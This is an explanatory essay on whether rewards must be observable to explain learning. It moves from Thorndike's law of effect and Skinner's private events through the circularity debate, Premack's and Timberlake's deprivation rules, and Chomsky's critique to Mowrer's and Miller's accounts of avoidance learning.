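# Must rewards be observable to explain learning and behaviour?

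## What is a reward, and who has to observe it?

In psychology, a reward is an event or state that an animal or person works for, such as food, money, praise or the end of pain. In machine learning, where programs improve with data or practice, a reward is the number that a programmer sets a learning rule to maximise. Both fields explain changes in behaviour by the rewards that came with them. This explanation is easy to accept when everyone can see the reward. Often nobody can, and psychologists have argued since the early twentieth century about whether an unseen reward explains anything.

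*Reward and Punishment*, Staddon's textbook chapter on animal learning, describes a hungry rat in a small box, in its first session with a lever that released food pellets. The rat pressed the lever once at the start, once after nearly an hour and once after about 95 minutes. Each press produced food, but none of the three led to more pressing. After the fourth press, the rat pressed rapidly, slowing only towards the end, presumably as it grew less hungry. The reward seems to be the pellet, which the experimenter can count and the rat can eat.

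A dog stands in a box with a low barrier across the middle. A buzzer sounds, and some seconds later a current runs through the floor on the dog's side. At first the dog jumps the barrier when the shock starts. After some repetitions it jumps at the buzzer, before the current comes on, and may go on doing so for a long time without another shock. No visible reward follows the jump. If the reward is relief from fear, the dog may feel it, but a bystander cannot see it.

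A young songbird that has heard an adult sing practises alone for weeks until its own song resembles the one it heard. Nobody feeds it for a good attempt. If it has a reward, the reward arises inside the bird, perhaps as a match between the sound it makes and the sound it remembers, and an observer would have to look for it in the brain. We don't know whether the bird itself perceives such a reward.

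### The law of effect

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by working a latch, and he timed their escapes, which became faster with practice. From such work he drew a principle that he called the law of effect, which he set out in *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911). Under this law, when satisfaction accompanies or closely follows a response, the animal connects that response more firmly with the situation and is more likely to repeat it there. Discomfort weakens the connection, and the greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the more the connection changes.

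Thorndike defined "satisfaction" by what an animal does, not by its feelings, which nobody can inspect. A satisfying state of affairs is one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. He thought only observation could settle which states satisfy a given animal. Later psychologists hoped to improve on this with a short list of basic drives such as hunger, thirst and sex. But those drives don't explain why rats explore new places, or why, as Staddon notes, a rat that gets a weak shock for pressing a lever is likely to press it again. Psychologists went back to identifying rewards by the animal's reaction, which leaves them open to a charge of circularity.

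Thorndike's definition already included rewards that nobody else provides. He listed relief from pain alongside food for the hungry and sleep for the tired. He also thought it possible that a child learning to talk feels a special satisfaction when it makes a sound like one it remembers, which is very similar to the songbird's case.

The word "closely" matters too. Thorndike imagined four boxes whose doors opened one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turned a button. The cat would learn fastest with the first and almost certainly never with the last. A shock ten or twenty seconds after an act, he wrote, has little or no effect on it. This is why the dog is such an awkward case: the absence of a shock does not happen at any particular second. A theorist who wants to keep Thorndike's law has to find something that happens to the dog just after it jumps, and a drop in fear is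 the best-known candidate. (The pressure is somewhat weaker than Thorndike supposed. Later experiments showed that closeness in time is not enough for a reward to work, and Staddon adds that it may not always be necessary.)

### Reinforcers and the two kinds of conditioning

Psychologists now mostly speak of reinforcers, which are events that make the behaviour they follow more frequent. Punishers, such as a shock that stops a rat from taking the wrong path in a maze, make the behaviour they follow less frequent. The psychologist B. F. Skinner described a demonstration of reinforcement in a 1953 book, excerpted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *The Possibility of a Science of Human Behavior* (2014). An experimenter watches a pigeon's head against a scale on the far wall, picks a height the head seldom reaches, and opens a food tray whenever the head rises above it. Within a minute or two,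 the bird hardly ever lowers its head below that height. The food is the reinforcer, and this kind of learning, in which behaviour changes because of its consequences, is called operant conditioning.

In classical conditioning, which the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs, the learner learns that one event predicts another, regardless of what the learner does. In Skinner's example, a dentist's treatment hurts, and eventually the waiting room and the sound of the drill alone make the patient anxious. The patient's own actions did not link the sound to the pain.

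A primary reinforcer works without prior training. Saccharin is one for rats, which will learn a response to get it even if they have never tasted it. A conditioned reinforcer works because it has been paired with another reinforcer. For example, if a feeder clicks before every pellet, the click alone may keep a rat pressing a lever for a while.

Even the rat's reward is hard to identify. Clark Hull, whose mathematical theory of learning appeared in 1943, thought that the reinforcer was not the pellet itself but a reduction in the rat's hunger drive, a psychological state that eases sooner than the body's need for nutrients, according to *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*, a university course chapter. Sheffield and Roby then trained rats with saccharin, which has no food value. Hull responded by proposing that the reward was a lessening of the sensations that go with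 hunger, such as stomach contractions. In both versions, the experimenter can see the pellet but has to infer the reward.

### Three senses of "observable"

When someone objects that a reward is unobservable, it helps to ask who or what can't observe it. A reward is *observed by the experimenter* if someone other than the learner can detect and measure it. It is *noticed by the learner* if the learner perceives it and, when the learner is a person, could report it. It is *received by the learning rule* if its value is available to the process that changes behaviour. People often confuse these conditions, but a reward can meet some of them without meeting the others.

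A person can notice a reward that an observer misses. For example, a man who is afraid of lifts feels relief when he takes the stairs. He notices the relief and could report it, but someone watching him records only that he took the stairs.

The opposite happens to someone learning to wiggle their ears, an example from Skinner's 1953 book. A friend can see each twitch, but the learner cannot feel which efforts moved the ears, so the successful efforts are reinforced no more than the others. For patients relearning to use a partly paralysed limb, Skinner mentions a remedy in which an instrument or an instructor amplifies the feedback from slight movements. Even if the therapist has a perfect record of the patient's successes, it may not help the patient until someone passes that information on.

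For the learning rule, suppose that a programmer writes a program to play draughts and logs a point for every game it wins. The procedure that adjusts the program only copies moves from a collection of expert games and never reads the log. The programmer knows the reward exactly, and it has changed nothing in the program. (One may doubt whether such a number still deserves the name of reward.)

Noticing a reward and receiving it are the easiest pair to confuse, and Skinner did not separate them. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's text, he wrote that the consequences of behaviour must stimulate the learner, and then, in the ear-wiggling example, that the learner must "know" when the ears move. These requirements differ, because a signal might reach the process that changes a person's behaviour without the person being able to report it.

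### Why behaviourists wanted causes they could see

John B. Watson, the first psychologist to call for behaviourism outright, complained that disputes over introspection had no obvious end. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, Watson (1913) wrote that people suspect the apparatus when a physicist cannot reproduce a result, but when a psychologist cannot reproduce an introspective result, they suspect the psychologist of being untrained in introspection. Psychologists could not agree whether there were four colour sensations or a very large number, and Watson expected similar quarrels two hundred years later unless they dropped the method. He wanted psychology to discard all reference to consciousness and aim to predict and control behaviour.

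Watson ruled out only things that no one but their owner could inspect. He believed that thinking consists of slight movements of the speech muscles, mainly in the larynx. Those movements happen inside the body, and he admitted that they might always be hard to examine. He accepted them anyway, because they are movements and a good enough instrument could register them. By that standard, the slowing of the dog's racing heart after it jumps counts as evidence, but a feeling of relief does not.

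Watson also did not think that people were the final authority on what affects them. He proposed a test for a man who insists that two reds are identical: keep swapping their positions and punish him for responding to one of them. If the man learns to respond differently to the two, even after a great many trials, the difference affects him, whatever he says. Watson was describing a procedure and had no results, but it shows how learning could reveal a sensitivity that the learner denies.

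Skinner had a different objection to explaining behaviour by inner states, which was "not that they do not exist, but that they are not relevant". He described a chain of three links: something done to the organism from outside, such as withholding water; an inner condition, thirst; and behaviour, drinking. If we infer the thirst from the drinking, then "he drinks because he is thirsty" explains nothing. If we infer it from the hours without water instead, we can relate the drinking directly to those hours, without mentioning thirst.

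The argument is valid as long as each link lawfully determines the next and somebody knows the animal's history, though the second condition is demanding. Skinner conceded that direct information about the middle link would predict behaviour better than information about the first, because it concerns the animal's present condition and no one would need to reconstruct its past. He replied that such information was seldom, if ever, available, but that was a limitation of the instruments of 1953. He also argued that better instruments would still leave the outside conditions to be analysed, a point that holds up better today.

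Twenty years later, in *About Behaviorism*, Skinner (1974) distinguished his view from what he called methodological behaviourism. Methodological behaviourists mostly granted that mental events exist but excluded them because no two observers could agree about them. Skinner did not require such agreement and included private events, meaning events inside the skin that only one person can observe. According to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 17*, a private event is distinguished by "its limited accessibility", and nobody has shown that it has any special nature. Skinner counted private events as part of behaviour, with the same kinds of physical dimensions as public ones. He wrote in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Contingencies of Reinforcement. Chapter 8*, "The skin is not that important as a boundary." But he denied that feelings cause what people do.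 He saw them as by-products of the same genetic and personal history that produces the behaviour.

Watson would leave the stair-climbing man's feeling of relief out of the science. Skinner would let it in, as something the man observes in his own body, but would still refuse to explain the stair-climbing by it. However, if an event inside the skin is physically like any other, nothing in Skinner's account of operant conditioning prevents it from acting as a reinforcer. A consequence has to stimulate the learner, but the stimulation could begin inside the body. Skinner's objection still applies to a theorist whose only evidence for the inner event is the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

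### A summary of the facts, or something in the animal?

Whether that objection applies to relief depends on what kind of theoretical term "relief" is. The psychologists MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) noticed that their colleagues used the same vocabulary for two kinds of theoretical term, and proposed a separate name for each.

An intervening variable is a summary of measured relations. Electrical resistance is their example from physics: to give a wire's resistance is to say what current a given voltage will produce in it. Their main example from psychology is Hull's "habit strength", H, which he defined by an equation:

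H = M (1 − e^(−kw)) · e^(−jt) · e^(−ut′) · (1 − e^(−iN))

Here w is the amount of reinforcement, t is its delay, t′ is the mismatch in time between the stimulus and the response, and N is the number of reinforcements so far. M sets the ceiling, and k, j, u and i are constants. An experimenter can measure all four variables, so the question of whether habit strength really exists is only the question of whether they combine as the equation states. The brackets could also be multiplied out and the terms regrouped. MacCorquodale and Meehl counted fifteen alternative sets of intervening variables that would serve equally well, so the choice among them is a matter of convenience.

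A hypothetical construct is a supposed real entity or process that nobody has observed directly, like the electron. For example, a physicist who assumes that a gas consists of tiny moving particles can derive, with some simplifying assumptions, the law that the gas's pressure times its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature. But the law alone doesn't imply that the particles exist. A hypothetical construct goes beyond the facts that support it, so it could be false even if all those facts are true.

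Fear can be either. A psychologist might use "fear" as shorthand for a formula that relates how fast the dog jumps to the strength of the shock and the number of times it has followed the buzzer. This use is justified as long as the formula fits, but saying that a reduction in fear rewards the dog adds nothing to the formula. Or the psychologist might mean a state that starts in the dog at the buzzer and subsides after the jump. Because this use claims that the state exists, it could be wrong, but it could also explain the dog's behaviour. O. Hobart Mowrer and Neal Miller argued that a reduction in fear reinforces avoidance, and MacCorquodale and Meehl classed "anxiety", as Mowrer and Miller used the word, as a hypothetical construct.

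MacCorquodale and Meehl accepted that a construct could refer to something unobserved, as much of physics does. They required that the supposed thing be compatible with what neighbouring sciences know, which for a state inside a dog means physiology. They objected to theorists who change the meaning of a term partway through. Freud's followers could introduce libido as a name for a person's sexual needs, then a few pages later describe it as flowing, getting dammed up and turning into anxiety, although the nervous system has nothing for it to flow through.

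## Does an unseen reward explain behaviour or only rename it?

A rat in a T-shaped maze at first turns left and right about equally often, but after enough runs it turns right nearly every time. Someone asks why, and a psychologist answers that something reinforced the right turns. A reinforcer is by definition something that follows a behaviour and makes it more frequent, so the answer adds only that something after the right turns caused the increase the person already knew about.

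The answer rules out some explanations, such as that rats drift to the right as they grow older. But it doesn't name the event responsible or help us predict what the rat will do in the next maze. The law of effect seems to have the same defect. If we put the definition of a reinforcer into the law, we get a statement that no experiment could contradict: when an event that makes behaviour more frequent follows some behaviour, that behaviour becomes more frequent.

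The psychologist Leo Postman raised the objection in a history of the law of effect, which Meehl (1950) quoted at length in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*. Postman wrote that a critic could reword Thorndike's definition of satisfaction as "The animal does what it does because it does it". He thought this was probably not quite fair, but he complained that Thorndike had made no serious attempt to find out what satisfied an animal except by seeing what it learned.

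The same difficulty arises when the reward is visible. Skinner gave pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they were doing, and usually some movement became more frequent. He concluded that the food had happened to arrive just after that movement and had reinforced it. *On the “Strength” of Behavior* quotes a complaint from the psychologist William Timberlake that reinforcement here "was inferred solely from an outcome". Skinner could see the food, but his evidence that it had reinforced that movement was that the movement increased.

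### Meehl's reply

Meehl thought that the law of effect had many difficulties but that circularity was not one of them. A definition is circular if its terms depend on the term being defined. The definition of a reinforcer doesn't do this, because an experimenter can recognise a stimulus and a response, and tell whether the response has become more frequent, without using the concept of reinforcement. A proof is circular if it assumes its own conclusion, but nobody was trying to prove the law that way. Psychologists on both sides were testing it with experiments, which would have been pointless if it were true by definition.

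He admitted that something still felt wrong. Whenever an animal acts, some stimulus changes, if only the feeling of its own muscles. So when behaviour becomes more frequent, a theorist can always call some event the reinforcer.

One remedy would be to define reinforcers by something other than their effect on behaviour, and Meehl considered three options. A definition based on pleasure would leave out animals and people's unconscious motives. One based on physical properties would fail because food, water, a mate and the switching off of a light have no obvious property in common. Hull proposed drive reduction, but in 1950 nobody could say which events in the nervous system this meant, even for hunger.

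Meehl therefore went back to effects on behaviour. He imagined a Martian scientist, who has never wanted anything except perhaps knowledge, watching the rat in the maze. When the rat turns right, it twists its body to the right, gets closer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus, enters a knotty wooden box, and finds a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these consequences across many rats. Changing the wall, the box or the direction of the twist makes almost no difference. Without the seeds, the rats develop no preference, and when the seeds are moved, the rats tend to follow them. The Martian would also find that the seeds work poorly on rats that have just eaten, which he can tell from their feeding times without guessing how hungry they feel.

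The Martian can now say that the seeds reinforced the right turns, and this could have been false. The claim is more useful if it also applies outside the maze. *Reinforcement in Applied Settings* (Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan, 1991) describes Meehl's proposal that a stimulus that acts as a reinforcer in one situation should also do so in others. If the seeds strengthen right turns, they should also strengthen lever presses in a box that the rat has never seen. Explaining the lever pressing by the seeds is then not circular, because the evidence that the seeds are a reinforcer comes from the maze.

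Meehl was also willing to allow rewards that nobody had noticed. If an animal learned a series of responses without food, water or any other usual reward, he expected Hull's followers to suggest that something in the situation had become a conditioned reinforcer. He saw no harm in this, as long as some other experiment, however remote, could confirm it. If the animal had learned a maze that ended in a white box, for example, they might show that it had often eaten in a similar box, and then test whether it would learn something new with only a white box as the reward.

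The proposal turned out to be too simple. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan found three assumptions in it and argued that all of them were wrong:

- Reinforcers and punishers form two separate lists. But the psychologist David Premack found that access to an object would reinforce some of a monkey's actions and not others.
- A reward works because it comes close in time to the response. But Premack also found that drinking often followed wheel running by chance in a thirsty rat, without any increase in running.
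- The animal must have gone without the reward for a long time. But experimenters could turn a reinforcer into a non-reinforcer by changing the terms on offer within a session, without changing what the animal got outside it.

Teachers and therapists face the same problem when a toy works as a reward for one child but not another, or for the same child one day but not the next.

These failures count against Meehl's proposal, but they support his main point, because observations of a monkey cannot contradict a statement that is true by definition.

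### A reinforcer of what?

Premack (1959), in *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws*, thought the question "Is this stimulus a reinforcer?" was incomplete without "With respect to what Rs?", where an R is a response. He treated the reward as an activity, such as drinking, while others had treated it as a thing, such as water. To apply his rule, an experimenter makes two activities freely available and measures how much time the animal spends on each. The more probable activity should reinforce the less probable one, but not the reverse.

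Premack tested this on children with sweets and a pinball machine, according to *What Is the Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Reinforcement* (Eisenberger, Karpman and Trattner, 1967). Children who had spent more time eating than playing played more pinball when playing earned them sweets, but did not eat more when eating earned them pinball. Children who preferred pinball did the reverse. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan mention a summer camp where boys aged ten to twelve brushed their teeth far more once they had to do so before swimming.

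The free session keeps the explanation from being circular. Someone who has watched how the boys spend their time in it can predict that swimming will reinforce toothbrushing before any boy picks up a brush, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong.

Premack's rule does not specify how much of one activity should earn how much of the other, and this omission matters. Eisenberger and colleagues gave 39 students a metal bar and a wheel with a handle, and let them use either for five minutes. For the next five minutes the wheel was locked, and each press of the bar unlocked it for ten seconds. Thirty-six of the students had spent more time on the wheel than on the bar, so Premack's rule predicted that they would now press more. Fourteen of the 18 who had pressed least in the free period did, but only 7 of the 18 who had pressed most.

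The frequent pressers had little reason to press more. If a student had freely pressed the bar 40 times and turned the wheel for 150 seconds, for example, they would now need only 15 presses to earn the same 150 seconds.

This suggests a different rule. Call the activity that the schedule demands the required activity, and the one that it gives access to the reward activity. When both are free, the animal does an amount Oi of the required activity and an amount Oc of the reward activity. The schedule then demands I units of the required activity for every C units of the reward activity. An animal that keeps to its usual Oi will earn Oi × C/I of the reward activity, which is less than its usual Oc whenever

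I/C > Oi/Oc

In that case the animal must do more of the required activity than usual to recover what it has lost. Eisenberger and colleagues called this condition response suppression. Timberlake and James Allison developed the idea in 1974 under the name response deprivation. A course handout, Appalachian State University's *Timberlake & Allison (1974) Response Deprivation Theory*, describes reinforcement as an increase in the required activity that recovers the lost access.

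Suppose a rat with free access to a wheel and a water tube runs for 300 seconds and drinks for 100, so the baseline ratio of running to drinking (Oi/Oc) is 3. An experimenter then requires 60 seconds of running for every 10 seconds of drinking, so the required ratio (I/C) is 6. If the rat runs for its usual 300 seconds, it gets only 50 seconds of drinking, and it would have to run for 600 to get the full 100. The deprivation rule predicts that it will run for more than 300 seconds, though not necessarily for 600. Premack's rule predicts no increase, because the rat drinks less than it runs when both are freely available.

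If the experimenter lowers the requirement to 20 seconds of running for 10 seconds of drinking, I/C falls to 2. The rat's usual amount of running would now earn it 150 seconds of drinking, more than it did when it could drink freely, so drinking should not reinforce running at all. The rat is as thirsty as before, and only the running requirement has changed.

Eisenberger and colleagues tested a case where the two rules disagree. They reversed their first arrangement, so that 27 new students had to turn the wheel ten times for each press of the bar. Turning was the more probable activity for 21 of these students. These 21 had also pressed more than a tenth as often as they turned, so the new requirement deprived them of pressing. Sixteen of them turned the wheel more than they had in the free period. The median rose from 323 to 695 eighths of a turn.

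Perhaps the students turned the wheel only because they had less chance to press the bar. To check, the experimenters forbade other students to press the bar at all, and turning the wheel earned them nothing. All eight who met the same condition turned the wheel less than before, and their median fell from 226 to 106.

The experimenters had told the first group about the ten turns, so some students may have turned the wheel to oblige. Experiments with rats avoid this problem. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan report that when Timberlake and Wozny limited rats' access to food relative to running, the rats ran more, and when they limited running relative to food, the rats ate more. The overall food deprivation stayed the same. Premack had found that a schedule which kept running and drinking in their usual proportion had no effect, as the deprivation rule predicts.

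If an experimenter can time the activities, they can identify the reinforcer before any learning takes place. This is harder with a hidden reward. To apply the deprivation rule to relief from fear, an experimenter would need to know how much relief a dog would take if relief were freely available, and it is not obvious what to measure. The rule also raises a difficulty for anyone who thinks that rewards work simply by being pleasant. They would have to explain why drinking reinforces running when a drink requires one amount of running but not when it requires another, even though the rat is equally thirsty both times.

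### Rewards that are only hoped for

In 1957 Skinner published *Verbal Behavior*, which applied the principles of the lever box to speech. Speakers seldom get anything like a pellet, and Skinner often wrote that their behaviour reinforced itself automatically. The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked the book in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959). He accepted Skinner's definition of a reinforcer in the laboratory, where an experimenter who studies the timing of pellets already knows that pellets reinforce behaviour. Outside the laboratory, he thought the definition was useless unless someone could say which stimuli reinforce and in what circumstances.

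Chomsky separated the claim that reinforcement is enough to produce learning from the claim that learning *requires* reinforcement. The first is true by definition if learning just means that a response gets stronger. The second could be informative, but only if some events don't count as reinforcers, and Chomsky found hardly anything in Skinner's examples that Skinner would exclude. In Skinner's account, a man talks to himself because of the reinforcement he receives, and a child alone in a nursery reinforces its own babbling by producing sounds it has heard from others. An artist is reinforced by the work's effect on other people, and a writer's reinforcement may come from readers who live centuries later. Chomsky concluded that, as Skinner used the term, a reinforcing stimulus need not reach the person or even exist, since "it is sufficient that it be imagined or hoped for".

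Some of these examples are worse than others. The child in the nursery makes a sound that the child can hear and an observer can record, and the sound could easily affect whatever process changes the child's babbling. Readers in later centuries cannot affect a dead writer, so anything that reinforces the writing has to happen in the writer's lifetime. It could be a pleasant thought about future readers. Such a thought could be a real event, and Skinner's view of private events allows for it. But if the only evidence for the thought is that the writer keeps writing, Chomsky's complaint is justified.

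Chomsky suspected that "reinforcing" had become a substitute for ordinary words. "X is reinforced by Y" might stand for "X wants Y", "X likes Y" or "X wishes that Y were the case", and using one term for all three hides the differences between them. The term also lost its laboratory precision when used this way. Much of Skinner's best-known work was on schedules of reinforcement, and Chomsky asked how anyone could tell on what schedule a person's thinking reinforces itself.

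A term as loose as "reinforcing" can be made to fit any result. If a child watches an adult use a comb and then tries to comb its own hair, a follower of Skinner can say that the child finds combing reinforcing. Theorists who relied on drives could make a similar move. Chomsky quotes the psychologist J. S. Brown on experiments in which monkeys worked at puzzles without any food. Brown remarked that an ingenious theorist could probably find some fragment of fear or frustration in every one of these experiments and insist that its reduction was the reward. Chomsky replied that an ingenious believer in phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly release, could do as well.

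Kenneth MacCorquodale, Meehl's co-author in 1948, published the main reply to Chomsky in 1970. Palmer's *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (2006) summarises and defends it. MacCorquodale granted that Skinner's account of speech was an untested hypothesis, but pointed out that this did not make it wrong. He thought it strange to suppose that different laws apply inside and outside the laboratory, so he argued that scientists should assume a laboratory principle holds generally until it fails. He also accused Chomsky of treating each cause Skinner named as if it were the only one, when Skinner had insisted that many causes act on speech at once.

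Chomsky answered in a footnote that he had never tried to disprove Skinner's claims. He said they were plainly false if taken literally and vacuous otherwise, and that MacCorquodale had defended them by giving them vacuous readings.

David Palmer, a behaviour analyst, replies that Skinner did mean them literally. Chomsky had written elsewhere that when Skinner calls a fascinating hobby reinforcing, he must mean that we enjoy it, not that the behaviour leading to it will become more probable. Skinner wrote in a note, "That is precisely what I did claim." Palmer also considers a joke that gets a hearty laugh. The teller does not repeat it to the same people, which looks like a failure of reinforcement, but is more likely to tell it to people who haven't heard it.

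The hobby is a good example for Skinner because enjoying a hobby differs from working for access to it, and one could test whether a person will work for it, as the summer camp did with swimming. The joke is a more awkward example. Palmer's explanation is sensible, but anyone can add a further cause whenever a supposed reinforcer fails, and unless they say beforehand which causes matter, no failure will count as evidence against it. MacCorquodale's assumption has a similar limit. If laughter works as a reinforcer in an experiment, we can reasonably expect it to work at a dinner party, but this gives us no reason to think that an unidentified reinforcer is reinforcing someone who is thinking alone.

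*How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* says that textbooks on language development often present the dispute between Skinner and Chomsky as if Chomsky had won, but it concedes that Skinner overstated his case.

### A child who hears a match

Automatic reinforcement is reinforcement by an effect of the behaviour itself, with no other person delivering it. Many cases are trivial, such as when someone closes a window and the draught stops. *The Role of Automatic Reinforcement in Shaping Speech* (Palmer, 2018) applies the idea to a much harder case, how children learn grammar.

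Parents do little to teach grammar. Palmer cites research by Brown and Hanlon in which parents corrected their children's facts more than their grammar. A child who said "Mommy not a boy, he a girl" got a delighted response, while a child who said in correct English that Walt Disney was on television on Sunday was told that it was on Tuesday. If approval did all the teaching, one might expect children to get their facts right before their grammar.

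Palmer suggests the children supply the missing reinforcement. They learn to understand other people's speech before they can speak well. When they speak, they hear what they say and can recognise when it matches the way other people talk. The match reinforces whatever they did to produce it. Unlike a parent's approval, it comes immediately, and it can happen every time they speak, even when nobody is listening. Palmer thinks the match itself is the reinforcer, rather than the pleasantness of the sound, because people also learn the insults that others have used against them.

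An experimenter could record the child and the parent and measure how similar they sound, but this wouldn't show whether the similarity rewards the child. Palmer acknowledges that the theory could easily become circular. A theorist might say that someone did something because it was automatically reinforced, then cite how often the person does it as evidence of the reinforcement. Palmer also admits that people sometimes use the term "automatic reinforcement" to cover their ignorance, but he says the reinforcement may still be real.

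The experiments Palmer describes give limited support. In one group of studies, experimenters made a speech sound and immediately gave the child a reinforcer, hoping that children who rarely vocalised would start making the sound. Palmer counts at least twelve such studies. Four found no effect, and most of the others found one only in some children. Even a clear success would show only that a sound can become a conditioned reinforcer, not that a match between the child's own sound and one they have heard can.

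In an experiment on the passive voice, six children aged between two and a half and four and a half took turns with an experimenter describing pictures. The experimenter always used the passive, as in "The snake is being licked by the dog." The experimenter said "That's right" when a child used the active voice and nothing when a child used the passive. One four-year-old began with active sentences like "The zebra is painting the peacock" and later said "The elephant is being pulled by the mouse."

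The child moved towards the experimenter's grammar and away from the praise, so praise cannot explain the change. This is evidence against the view that adults have to deliver the reward. But it fits equally well with a simpler theory, that children imitate what they hear without any reward. Chomsky had noticed the same ambiguity in Skinner's remarks about parrots. Skinner denied that parrots have an instinct to imitate and said that successful imitation reinforces them, but Chomsky found it hard to see any difference between the two explanations.

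Meehl's proposal can be tested. If sounding like an adult is a reinforcer for a child, it should strengthen behaviour other than speech. An experimenter could give the child a microphone and two buttons, one of which makes the child's voice come back sounding like the adult's. A child who finds this match rewarding should come to prefer that button, whereas an instinct to imitate gives no particular reason to expect this preference.

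### Taking the sensation away

Therapists see automatic reinforcement in people who repeat an action for hours without any obvious purpose. Palmer describes one person, LG, who twiddles bits of string in front of his eyes. Palmer writes that saying the twiddling reinforces itself is utterly circular, though it may be correct. LG's case does provide some independent evidence, because he will pull threads out of his socks and shred tissues to get something to twiddle. This shows that he will work for the string, but not what he gets from it.

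Palmer proposes ways to test whether sound is the reward for two other people who make loud, repetitive noises. One is to record the noises and see whether each person will switch on the recording. Another is to amplify their voices through headphones. If they vocalise for the sound, they should become quieter, because they could get the same effect with less effort.

In the late 1970s the psychologist Arnold Rincover tested supposed automatic reinforcers by masking the sensation, a procedure known as sensory extinction. In ordinary extinction, an experimenter stops delivering a reinforcer, and the behaviour that depended on it usually declines. The experimenter cannot stop delivering a sensation that a child produces alone, but may be able to block it. Suppose a child constantly spins a plate on a table, and a therapist suspects that the noise is the reward. A thick cloth on the table would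 muffle the noise while still letting the child see and feel the plate. If the noise is the reward, the spinning should decline. If it does not, the therapist was probably wrong.

The child might also spin the plate less on the cloth because the cloth is new, or because the plate spins less well on it. The therapist can partly check this by taking the cloth away again, and can check it better by keeping the cloth and playing the noise through a loudspeaker whenever the child spins the plate. If muffling the noise makes no difference, the therapist can reasonably propose that the child likes the sight of the spinning plate, as long as the therapist then tests this by blocking the sight. A therapist who keeps proposing new sensations without blocking any of them has gone back to saying that the child spins the plate because something reinforces it.

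### When a hidden reward is testable

A theorist who proposes a hidden reward must identify it independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The evidence could be a person's report, a measurement of the body, or the reward's effect on some other behaviour, as when LG pulls threads from his socks. Premack's free sessions provided such evidence for observable rewards.

Independent evidence that a reward exists does not show that it caused the behaviour in question. Skinner's pigeons received food, and food reinforces pigeons' behaviour, but this did not establish that it had reinforced a particular turn of the head. To show this, the theorist also has to be able to increase, remove or mask the reward while changing as little else as possible.

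Finally, the theorist has to say in advance how the behaviour should change and which result would count against the theory. For example, the deprivation rule predicts that drinking will reinforce running if the ratio is 6 but not if it is 2. Chomsky raised a harder test for the claim that a writer works for the sake of imagined readers. He wrote that researchers sometimes work feverishly on a paper they know nobody else will read. If the thought of readers were the only reward for writing, these researchers should stop. A theorist can answer that they have a different reward, such as satisfied curiosity. The theorist then needs separate evidence of the curiosity, a way to change it, and a prediction about what the researchers will do once it is satisfied.

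## What rewards an animal for avoiding a shock that does not come?

In *Punishment*, a 1963 lecture, the psychologist Richard Solomon described two ways to teach a rat to run down a six-foot alley with an electrified floor. In escape training, the shock starts when the gate of the start box rises and lasts until the rat reaches the goal box. In avoidance training, the gate rises five seconds before the shock is due, and the rat usually learns to run fast enough to avoid it.

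The law of effect easily explains escape, because the rat runs and the pain stops. A rat that avoids the shock has no pain before or after it runs. The mere absence of shock is hard to count as the reward because, as *Safety out of control* notes, the nonoccurrence of an unpleasant event is "a ubiquitous condition". The rat is also not being shocked while it eats or sleeps, so such a reward would strengthen almost everything it does.

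The earliest answer was that avoidance needs no reward. Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidance learning*, trace this idea to the Russian physiologist Vladimir Bekhterev, whose dogs learned to bend a leg at a signal that came before a shock. Bekhterev thought this was a conditioned reflex, like the salivation of Pavlov's dogs. However, Pavlov's dogs got their food whether or not they salivated, while a dog that bends its leg in time cancels the shock. Each success gives the dog the signal without the shock, which should weaken a conditioned reflex. The response seemed to depend on its consequences, but behaviourists could not accept that a shock that had not happened yet caused the movement.

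### Mowrer's two factors

Mowrer's solution, from 1947, was that something does happen just after the response, inside the animal. For a dog in a box with a barrier and a buzzer, two-factor theory works like this:

1. The buzzer sounds and a shock follows. After some repetitions, the dog fears the buzzer. This is the first factor, classical conditioning.
2. The buzzer sounds again, and the dog is afraid before any shock arrives.
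3. The dog jumps the barrier, which turns the buzzer off.
4. Without the buzzer, the dog's fear falls.
5. The fall in fear reinforces the jump, so the dog jumps more readily next time. This is the second factor, operant conditioning.

According to the theory, the dog is escaping from a frightening buzzer, and Mowrer regarded avoiding the shock as a by-product. The dog need not notice its relief, as long as the fall in fear affects whatever process makes jumping more likely.

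Neal Miller agreed with Mowrer about the jump but not about how the dog comes to fear the buzzer. *Learning and Motivation*, an account of Miller's work, lists four things that he and John Dollard thought a learner needs: a drive, a cue, a response and a reward. In avoidance, these are fear, the buzzer, the jump and the fall in fear. Miller thought that fear was itself a learned response and that its reward was the drop in distress when the shock ended. Mowrer thought that the dog would learn to fear the buzzer if the buzzer and the shock merely occurred together.

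Miller's version has the advantage of a single principle, but it oddly implies that relief from a shock rewards the dog for having been afraid. It also suggests that a long shock should teach fear less well than a short one, because the relief comes later. Krypotos and colleagues judge that Mowrer's theory fitted the experiments better.

### Can a fall in fear teach something new?

Both theories require that a fall in fear can act as a reinforcer. Miller tested this in an experiment published in 1948. He put rats in a white compartment with a grid floor and gave them shocks, which they could escape by running through a door into a black compartment. Then he turned the shock off for good and closed the door. A rat in the white compartment could now open the door only by turning a small wheel. About half of the rats learned to do this, and they got faster with practice. When Miller disconnected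 the wheel and made a lever open the door instead, these rats gradually stopped turning the wheel and learned to press the lever.

The rats received no shocks while they learned either response, so an end to pain could not have been the reward. Before the shocks, they had shown no marked preference for either compartment. Leaving the white compartment had become a reinforcer, and it strengthened two quite different actions, as Meehl's proposal requires. But Miller only saw the rats leave, and did not observe whether their fear fell. The black compartment may also have become attractive, because the pain had always stopped there.

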